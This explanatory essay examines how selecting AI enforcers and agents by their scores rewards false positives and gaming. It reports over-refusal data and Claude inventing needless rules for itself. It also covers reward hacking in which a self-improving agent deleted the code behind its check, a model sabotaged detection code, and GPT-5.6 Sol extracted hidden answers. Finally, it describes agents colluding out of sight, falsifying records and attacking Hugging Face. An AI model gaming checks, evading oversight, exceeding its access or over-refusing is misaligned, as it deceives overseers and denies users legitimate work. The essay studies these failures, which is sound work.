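The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer. At each step, one of the older laboratories closes. The program then picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes.

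When Smaldino and McElreath let only power vary, it rose until every test gave a positive result. They call this case unrealistic, since nobody could get away with such methods. They then fixed power at 0.8 and let effort vary, and effort fell while the share of false findings rose. Their formulas imply that a laboratory at the lowest effort the model allows would publish almost nine times as many findings as one at the starting level, and that about 88% of its findings would be false, compared with 36% at the starting level.

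In the model, laboratories could also repeat one another's studies. The penalty to the original laboratory for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for publishing the finding, yet replication only slowed the decline. This is probably partly because selection favors the laboratories at the top of the ranking. If checks are rare, some careless laboratories will escape them by luck and have the longest lists of publications. A company that audits a few of its enforcers and punishes them severely could have the same problem.

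The evidence from real science is weaker than the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies published between 1960 and 2011 in the social and behavioural sciences. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over time, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. Selection could explain this, but so could scientists knowingly choosing small, cheap studies to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

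Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that pressure to publish doesn't always favour bad methods. In their model, a laboratory can spend effort on theory, which lets it concentrate on hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Science was better when laboratories could choose between a better and a worse set of hypotheses than when they had free access to the better set.

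An enforcer could similarly learn to look in the right places or to tell rogue instances from harmless ones more accurately. Suppose an improved variant gives rogue instances an average score of 4 instead of 3. At a threshold of 4, it would catch 50 of them instead of 16, and remove 82 instances in all. But an ordinary variant with a threshold of 3.5 would remove about 264, so ranking by removals would select it over the better detector.

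Better detection can raise the count only so far because just 100 instances are rogue, while 999,900 harmless ones could be removed by mistake. A count of verified catches is fairer to the improved variant, which beats the looser one by 50 to 31. Selecting by verified catches would therefore both improve detection and lower thresholds, and someone who saw only the catches could not tell how much each had contributed.

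### Luck and easy postings

Some high scores are due only to chance. If ten identical variants with a threshold of 4 each patrol a similar network, they will average 48 removals, but individual counts will vary by about seven in either direction. The highest of the ten will typically be about 58. The next month, that variant's count will probably fall back towards 48.

Arbital's AI alignment article *Goodhart's Curse* shows how luck can favour bad options over good ones. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a typical error of $2. Five others would each lose $20, but their estimates have a typical error of $100. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate will belong to one of the losing actions. Each estimate is right on average, but the least precise ones tend to produce the highest numbers, and the person choosing looks only at the highest. Among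 enforcers, the equivalent of a losing action would be a variant with a short or erratic record.

Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, with observing that the top scorer is still the best bet if score and quality follow a joint bell curve and tend to rise together, though its quality will usually be less exceptional than its score. Picking the top scorer goes wrong in the threshold example because the relationship between score and quality reverses once thresholds fall below about 3.

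Where a variant is posted can distort the ranking more than luck does. A variant with a threshold of 4 will remove about 190 instances on a network with 1,000 rogue instances per million, four times as many as an identical variant on a network with 100 per million. The company would then copy the first variant for an advantage that came from its network. The 9th Infantry Division probably owed part of its record to its posting in the crowded Mekong Delta.

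Copying a variant that scored highest through luck or an easy posting does harm only if its other habits are worse than the other variants', because copying spreads those habits too.

### Goodhart's law

Askonas cited Goodhart's law to explain the body count. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it.

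These warnings cover several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and in each, choosing by a measure destroys the measure's relationship with the goal. The paper begins with a regulator who can't observe the goal and accepts every case that scores above a cut-off on the measure, much as a company keeps the top tenth of its enforcers.

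Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The measure equals the goal plus random error, so high scorers tend to have both high quality and favourable errors. If errors vary as much as quality does, on average only half of a winner's lead comes from higher quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may be accurate in a breeze but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. In the threshold example, enforcement improved as removals rose, until the threshold fell to about 3. Below that, removals kept rising but enforcement got worse. Someone who had studied only the higher thresholds would have learned a rule that was true there and wrongly applied it to the lower ones.

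In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. Suppose a security company notices that networks with more removals suffer fewer attacks, perhaps because skilled staff produce both results. If the company orders every enforcer to remove more, removals will rise, but the staff will be no more skilled and there may be just as many attacks.

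Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Colombia's false positives and police who misclassify crimes are also examples. The agent doesn't have to be the one being scored. If rogue AI knew that a company copied whichever variant removed the most, it could send harmless decoys to the variant that was worst at detecting it. The company would then copy the enforcer that the rogue AI preferred.

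Only adversarial Goodhart requires someone to work against the goal. The other three can make an enforcement count unreliable even when every person and program involved behaves honestly, so testing enforcers for deceit would not detect these failures.

### Muir's hens

So far we have assumed that one enforcer's work doesn't affect the others. When individuals share a space, one can also raise its own score by lowering the others'. Poultry breeders faced this problem with laying hens kept in groups, because hens peck and sometimes kill one another.

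According to Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, breeding from the most productive hens in a coop can reduce the total number of eggs, because those hens are also the nastiest. They argue that universities make the same mistake when they hire scientists by individual publications and overlook how those scientists helped or harmed the work of their students and colleagues.

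William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole groups. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his experiment, which began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. He housed each cockerel's daughters in a shared cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the group performed. Each cage held nine birds, according to a 2014 review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

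| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from a living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died in a year. Egg production rose mainly because the hens lived twice as long, and partly because they laid faster.

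Muir's 1996 paper compared group-selected hens with unselected hens in single cages, though popular accounts often present the experiment as a contest between selecting individuals and selecting groups. The comparison would reveal a general change, such as better feed, but Muir kept no unselected hens in shared cages to show how much of the fall in deaths was due to selection. The claim about individual selection comes from a later paper. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that individual selection failed in the hen research and produced birds that pecked and killed one another more.

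Their own experiment is a cleaner test. They bred two lines of quail for body weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to choose the parents in both. The only difference was that one line lived in cages of 16 relatives and the other in cages of 16 birds from different families. A bird that died before weighing, usually from fighting or pecking, counted as weighing nothing.

Over 18 breeding cycles, the quail housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per cycle, while those housed with unrelated birds gained 0.13 grams, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the later cycles, 6.6% of the birds housed with relatives died, compared with 8.5% of those housed with unrelated birds. A bully housed with unrelated birds takes weight from other families and so looks like a good bird to breed from, whereas bullying among relatives worsens the family's own results.

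Muir and colleagues estimated that for every gram a bird's own genes added to its weight, its 15 cage-mates together lost about 0.7 grams. Breeding from the heaviest birds therefore favoured genes that increased a bird's own weight but also reduced its cage-mates' weight, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

The pattern also appears outside birds. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites experiments in which selecting groups changed the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of the small plant *Arabidopsis*, while selecting individuals changed neither.

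Enforcers on the same network could also harm one another. One variant might seize suspects that another was still tracing, or use up computing power that the others needed, raising its own count while lowering theirs. A company could follow the quail experiment by giving each variant a separate part of the network staffed only by its own copies, so that any interference would lower that variant's own results.

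This would help only with harm inside the group. Muir could trust a cage's total because an egg is worth having whichever hen laid it. A company that ranked groups of enforcers by total removals would still choose the group with the lowest threshold for removing an instance, because the harmless instances it removed belong to no group and their loss lowers no group's score.

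## Do AI systems built to catch wrongdoing flag too much?

Many AI systems built to catch wrongdoing flag too much, though usually not because anyone rewarded them for the number of flags. Companies use AI to refuse dangerous requests, block suspicious prompts, find mistakes in code and hunt for security holes. In two of the cases below, a code critic and a bug bounty, people rewarded the number of problems found. In the others, developers accepted false positives out of caution, or the AI reacted to alarming words.

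### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Much like an enforcer's flag, a refusal can be wrong, and researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal. For example, someone asked Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model replied that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

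Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale measurement in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked alarming. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe to keep. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts nearly always refused more of the hard harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models refused the most harmful prompts and also the most harmless ones, with Claude 2.1 refusing 73% of the 80,000 harmless prompts. A company that chose among these models by how many harmful requests they refused would have picked one that also turned away many people with harmless requests.

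The hard prompts exaggerate how often models would refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three leading models had refused. They also found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, though later versions of GPT-3.5 also refused fewer harmful ones.

### Has the trade-off eased?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, repeated the comparison on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful replies to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.032, which is practically zero. A strict trade-off would put it close to −1.

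| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38. With Airavata included, the rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used, is about −0.32. So a trade-off remains among these models, but it is much weaker than in 2024.

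Some of the change comes from how the researchers measured safety. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful replies, so a model passed if it answered a harmful prompt harmlessly. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models as judges, which often disagreed about which replies were harmful, and such noise makes real relationships harder to detect. Their study also left out proprietary models, including Claude, which had shown the trade-off most clearly.

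Successive versions of one model are better evidence that the trade-off between harmful replies and needless refusals has eased. Qwen-1.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.85% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 4.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2 cut harmful replies to 0.33%, but its refusals of harmless prompts more than tripled. Qwen-2.5 then brought refusals back to 0.8% without giving more harmful replies.

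The trade-off also appears within a single model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it refuse more, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate adjustments and closed as the adjustments grew stronger, until the model refused nearly everything. The enforcers in the earlier examples faced the same choice of threshold.

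Current commercial models show both the improvement and the trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares models with and without the standing instructions the company adds in its chat app. The test's harmless requests are about sensitive subjects.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, chat app | Harmless requests refused, chat app |
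|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

All of these refusal rates are very low by 2024 standards, though Anthropic ran the tests itself on its own prompts. The instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they prevented 4.86 harmful replies per hundred harmful requests and caused 0.34 wrongful refusals per hundred harmless ones. If users send more than about 14 harmless sensitive requests for every harmful one, the wrongful refusals the instructions cause outnumber the harmful replies they prevent. The instructions may still be worthwhile, since a harmful reply can do far more damage than a refusal.

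Progress has also been uneven. According to the LessWrong review *Claude Opus 4 5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Opus 4.5 wrongly refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Filters in front of the model

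Anthropic's table leaves out the classifiers that screen requests before the model receives them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 7,664 prompts sent to Opus 5. The classifier stopped 794 of them, 517 of which were labelled harmless, so by those labels its precision was at most 35%. Opus 5 refused another 790, which means about half of the refused prompts never reached the model.

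The researchers were studying refusals, so their prompts were unlike ordinary traffic, and most users would trigger the filter far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 comparable blocks on the same prompts, and two smaller models had none. An enforcer AI might also combine a main model with separate filters, and a company that tested only the main model would miss the filters' false positives.

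Over-flagging affects people who defend computer systems more than most, because their work involves the vocabulary of attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, and the model built with the most emphasis on safety refused 19.5%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

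Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, blame excessive refusals on bans that cover whole topics. They propose that developers weigh how much answering a request would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender, and consider how often legitimate users make similar requests. They base the decision to refuse on a request's technical content because anyone can claim good intentions.

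Anthropic has also tried checking who is asking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for an ordinary user, 46 for a verified defender, and none for an approved team that tests security by simulating attacks. The model completed 34 of the approved team's attempts.

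Most of the blocks in the first two groups were probably what Anthropic intended, since the challenges involve attacks. But blocking a request can be correct if it comes from a stranger and a false positive if the same request comes from an authorised tester. An enforcer would have the same difficulty with a program that scans a network for weaknesses, since it could belong to an intruder or be the owner's security software.

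### Blocking out of caution, or to protect a business

Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than earlier ones, and it accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. The company only had to decide that a missed attack would be worse than an annoyed customer; it didn't need to reward the classifiers for blocking. Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to make the same choice, but Anthropic's stated reason is the model's capability.

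Commercial interest can also lead to blocks. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited some of Fable 5's answers about language-model research at launch, to stop competitors from using the model to build rivals. After users complained, the company withdrew the limits on 10 June 2026, two days after introducing them, and admitted it should have told people. Users who didn't know about the limits couldn't tell a deliberate restriction from a mistake, which made it harder to report false positives.

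The same article describes a cause that nobody chose. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, said that during long tasks Claude can invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic saw this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. For now, it advises asking Claude to review the rules it has set itself and drop the unnecessary ones. An enforcer that ran for months could accumulate restrictions in a similar way, and staff would not find the cause by looking for a faulty reward.

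### A critic with a bonus for each problem

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that reviews code written by other models, is closer to the body-count problem. It caught more bugs than human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how its developers controlled the balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones.

For each piece of code, the system generated 28 critiques, each of which highlighted passages with supposed problems. A separate model, trained on human judgements of critiques, gave each one a reward score, r. The system then chose the critique with the highest total:

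total = r + λn

Here n is the number of highlighted problems and λ is the bonus for each one. Adding a highlight raises the total as long as it lowers the reward score by less than λ. The bonus is the same for a real bug and an invented one, so only the reward score discourages false accusations.

In the invented example below, the reward model prefers the shortest critique.

| Critique | Problems highlighted | Reward score | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
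|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 1.9 |
| Long | 8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | **2.1** |

Tripling the bonus quadruples the number of accusations, even though the critiques haven't changed. OpenAI's researchers tried four settings and, for most of their results, used one that produced four highlights on average. They treated the number of highlights as adjustable and used a second measure to counterbalance it. A company that ranked enforcers by removals alone would be using the bonus without that second measure.

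A later paper, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found the same tension when it tested two kinds of AI code reviewer on two leading models. Reviewers designed to find every hidden problem reported so many false ones that the real problems were hard to pick out. A score based only on how many problems the reviewers resolved did not show this.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a November 2026 version of the benchmark, separately measures the share of known defects a reviewer finds and the share of its comments that a programmer could usefully act on. Even the best systems found only about a third of the known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. A reviewer can therefore make many useless comments and still miss most defects, so a long list of findings is poor evidence that it was thorough.

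### The end of curl's bug bounty

Curl is a free data-transfer program that runs on a very wide range of devices. In April 2019 its developers began paying people who reported security flaws in it. By 2026 AI-written reports of imaginary flaws had overwhelmed the developers. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that debunking the reports took a serious mental toll, according to LWN's *Stenberg*. Some reporters argued at length that whatever they had found was a critical vulnerability.

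Like most bug bounties, curl's rewarded only flaws that the developers confirmed, so it was stricter than a raw count. It had the same weakness as the verified count of removals discussed earlier, because the sender of a false report earned nothing but also lost nothing. Suppose a confirmed flaw pays $1,000 and an AI-written report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being confirmed. Each report is then worth a dollar on average, and it may cost only a few cents to produce. Someone who had to spend a day writing each report would need far better odds. Senders had no reason to count the hours that curl's volunteers lost checking the reports.

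LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that people now send their findings through the code-hosting site GitHub and receive no money. The project also refuses to help researchers claim rewards for curl flaws from anyone else, according to Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty*. In its new rules, the project threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste the developers' time.

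This solution also hurt honest researchers, who lost their payments too, and some of them had used AI well. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. He blames the people who send bad reports more than the technology.

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have used AI to find flaws on a much larger scale. Help Net Security reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. They were searching their own systems, so they had good reason to filter out false alarms that would waste their staff's time. But the total doesn't show how many false alarms they had to discard.

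### Cutting false positives without missing more

Fable 5.1's classifiers improved on Fable 5's. In Anthropic's tests, they flagged practically all the harmful hacking examples and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. Outside testers found no easy way around them. One firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

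Some of the reduction in blocks came from a policy change. Anthropic now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which it considers more useful to defenders, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. The classifiers also improved on work such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks.

Researchers can tell whether a detector is better or just has a different threshold by holding false positives constant and comparing hit rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this with monitors that look for signs of harm inside a model's processing. The researchers set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitors and the model each caught. The monitors had no real advantage over the model's own refusals.

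*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses a simpler rule, under which a method fails if it makes a model refuse more than 10% of harmless prompts. The researchers edited small parts of six models to make them refuse particular kinds of harmful request. Their method mostly stayed within the limit, while rival methods sometimes made models refuse more harmful prompts only by exceeding it.

Such comparisons depend on which harmless cases they include. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tested models on harmless prompts close to the boundary where they begin to refuse. Refusal rates were much higher than on the ordinary OR-Bench pool, and Llama 2 models, which had looked fairly lenient on that pool, refused far more. Similarly, an enforcer tested only on obviously innocent programs could have a very low false-positive rate and still delete the owner's security scanner.

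## Do AI systems game the scores they are chosen by?

Some do, and the clearest cases come from agents that write code. In one experiment, researchers kept, copied and modified agents based on their scores. This is the closest match so far to a company choosing among variants of an enforcer.

### An agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds up a collection of coding agents and uses them to produce new ones. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead.

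The system starts with a single agent, made up of a language model and the code around it, such as tools for editing files. Only the code changes. In each round:

1. The system picks an agent from the collection, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on up to 190 more if it does well.
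4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the collection.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These gains were mostly real. When the researchers replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent. Agents developed on one benchmark also did better on the other. Choosing by score can therefore produce better agents, as it did in the first two rounds of the threshold example.

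The system also differs from the cloud company's method by keeping weak agents. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A company that kept only its top variants would probably have dropped both.

### The agent that removed the check

When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote a fake record, complete with results, of a software test it had not run. Zhang and colleagues gave the system 150 rounds to fix this, using a new score with a maximum of 2.0.

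To detect when a model was only imitating a tool, the researchers had each agent's code record a special marker whenever the model really used one. An agent lost points if the marker appeared in the model's own text.

The best honest agent scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting fake tool records from the model's text. Anyone choosing by score would have kept another agent, which scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found no markers even when the model made things up.

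It is hard to tell whether the agent meant to defeat the check. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which could be an honest explanation. But the researchers found that such cases were more frequent when agents could see the code that checked them, so some of the cheating was probably meant to defeat the check.

Selecting by score can pick out cheating even when cheating is rare. If one change in a hundred disabled a check, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of 150 changes did so. Picking the top score would then select that change.

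The researchers caught this case because the system records every change, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia. The problem was not visible from the score alone.

### Looking for more cases

Sakana AI said the changes in its main experiments were aimed only at better coding. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined the published records of those runs and of four other systems. They counted a change to the harness, the code around a model, as tampering if it broke an obligation such as recording scores accurately or using only permitted data.

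| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

Selection did not remove the suspect changes. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some entered in the first ten rounds and were still there at the end, 80 to 100 rounds later.

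The table overstates how much the agents cheated. Wang and colleagues' definition covers changes regardless of intent or whether they raised the score, so it can include careless record-keeping. Their auditor was also an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a trial with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the innocent ones. If a round contained 15 innocent edits that were as easy to mistake as those in the trial, Luna would flag at least one about 62% of the time. Ordinary edits are probably easier to judge, because the innocent ones in the trial closely resembled the tampered ones. The low figure for AFlow also suggests that Luna didn't flag everything.

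Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to do the same auditing job. The share of tampering it caught rose from 48.2% to 83.4%, the third highest of the ten auditors. But the share of innocent edits it flagged also rose, from 35.2% to 81.2%. Someone who ranked the auditors by how much tampering they caught would have preferred it to Luna.

### Hiding the score

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. To discourage gaming, AIDE² shows the agent one set of results while it works on a task, then uses results from data the agent never sees to decide whether to keep it. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

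The researchers tested the agents for cheating on a kind of task not used in the selection. The agents had to speed up code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the code was still faster when it ran as part of a larger program. The first agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases and the last in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years cheated in 39%.

The number of cases with cheating fell from 21 to 12, a drop that chance could just about explain. The final agent led the engineers' agent by only three cases. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, the company that built the system. They couldn't identify which rewrites had reduced the cheating. To show that the hidden score was responsible, they would need to compare this run with one that selected agents by the visible score.

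The final agent also included a patch to the hidden scoring of one task, because the scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed. The researchers regard the patch as a repair, and it seems to have fixed a fault. But it also shows that an agent can alter how its work is scored even when it can't see the score.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets its evaluators change along with its agents, because agents can game a fixed test. It accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against answers known to be correct.

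### What a model learns from cheating

When developers retrain a single model toward a score, the model may learn more than the trick that raises the score. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew could be cheated. One trick was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests had run.

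The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time. A company that retrained an enforcer on an easily gamed score might therefore get one that also undermined the tools for checking it.

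Three remedies worked:

- The researchers could prevent the model from cheating during training.
- They could make its safety training more varied. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not when it was carrying out tasks.
- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

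The third remedy, inoculation prompting, means telling a model during training that it may cheat. It likely works because the model then doesn't learn to think of itself as a rule-breaker. This would help little with the body-count problem, because an enforcer trained this way would still game its count.

The researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks on which the tricks worked, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has these effects.

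### One model, three scores

Evaluators have to decide how to treat the results of a model that cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of coding task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, it reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

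| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range of reliable measurement |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of three estimates puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. METR considered none of them robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgment is evidence against counting cheating as success.

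Excluding runs in which a model cheated can bias an evaluation. Discarding them would have removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Similarly, a company that ignored an enforcer's suspicious removals could end up judging it only on easy cases.

Counting cheating as failure is better, but it works only if the testers notice the cheating. If two models cheat equally often, the one that hides it better will score higher.

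### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further to influence a score. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the incident for METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than the answers to their tasks.

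The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, much as Colombian soldiers planted weapons on their victims.

About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified actions, all of them small trials. Greenblatt writes in his shorter account of the investigation (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the automated scorer, but anyone who relied on the same records would have been misled too.

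Some of the agents' behaviour can't be explained by each one trying to raise its own score. Agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, and some recruited other agents to do the same. Those that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and against the rules, but joined partly because they thought the research would be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. If a company's enforcers behaved like this, penalising one variant for falsified records might not deter the others from helping it.

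Investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of events. An unreleased model was behind most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's report or the causes of the incident, so the investigators couldn't determine whether earlier training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to look into that question after such incidents.

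### Would an enforcer do this?

These systems wrote code or attacked test programs, and none was an enforcer. They could raise their scores by interfering with an automatic test. An enforcer judged by a simple count of removals would have less reason to interfere with its scoring, because it could raise its count by deleting harmless programs.

An enforcer would have a reason to tamper with its own logs once the company started checking removals against them. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed this kind of record. An enforcer that could not alter its logs, or the tests that scored it, would have far fewer opportunities to tamper.

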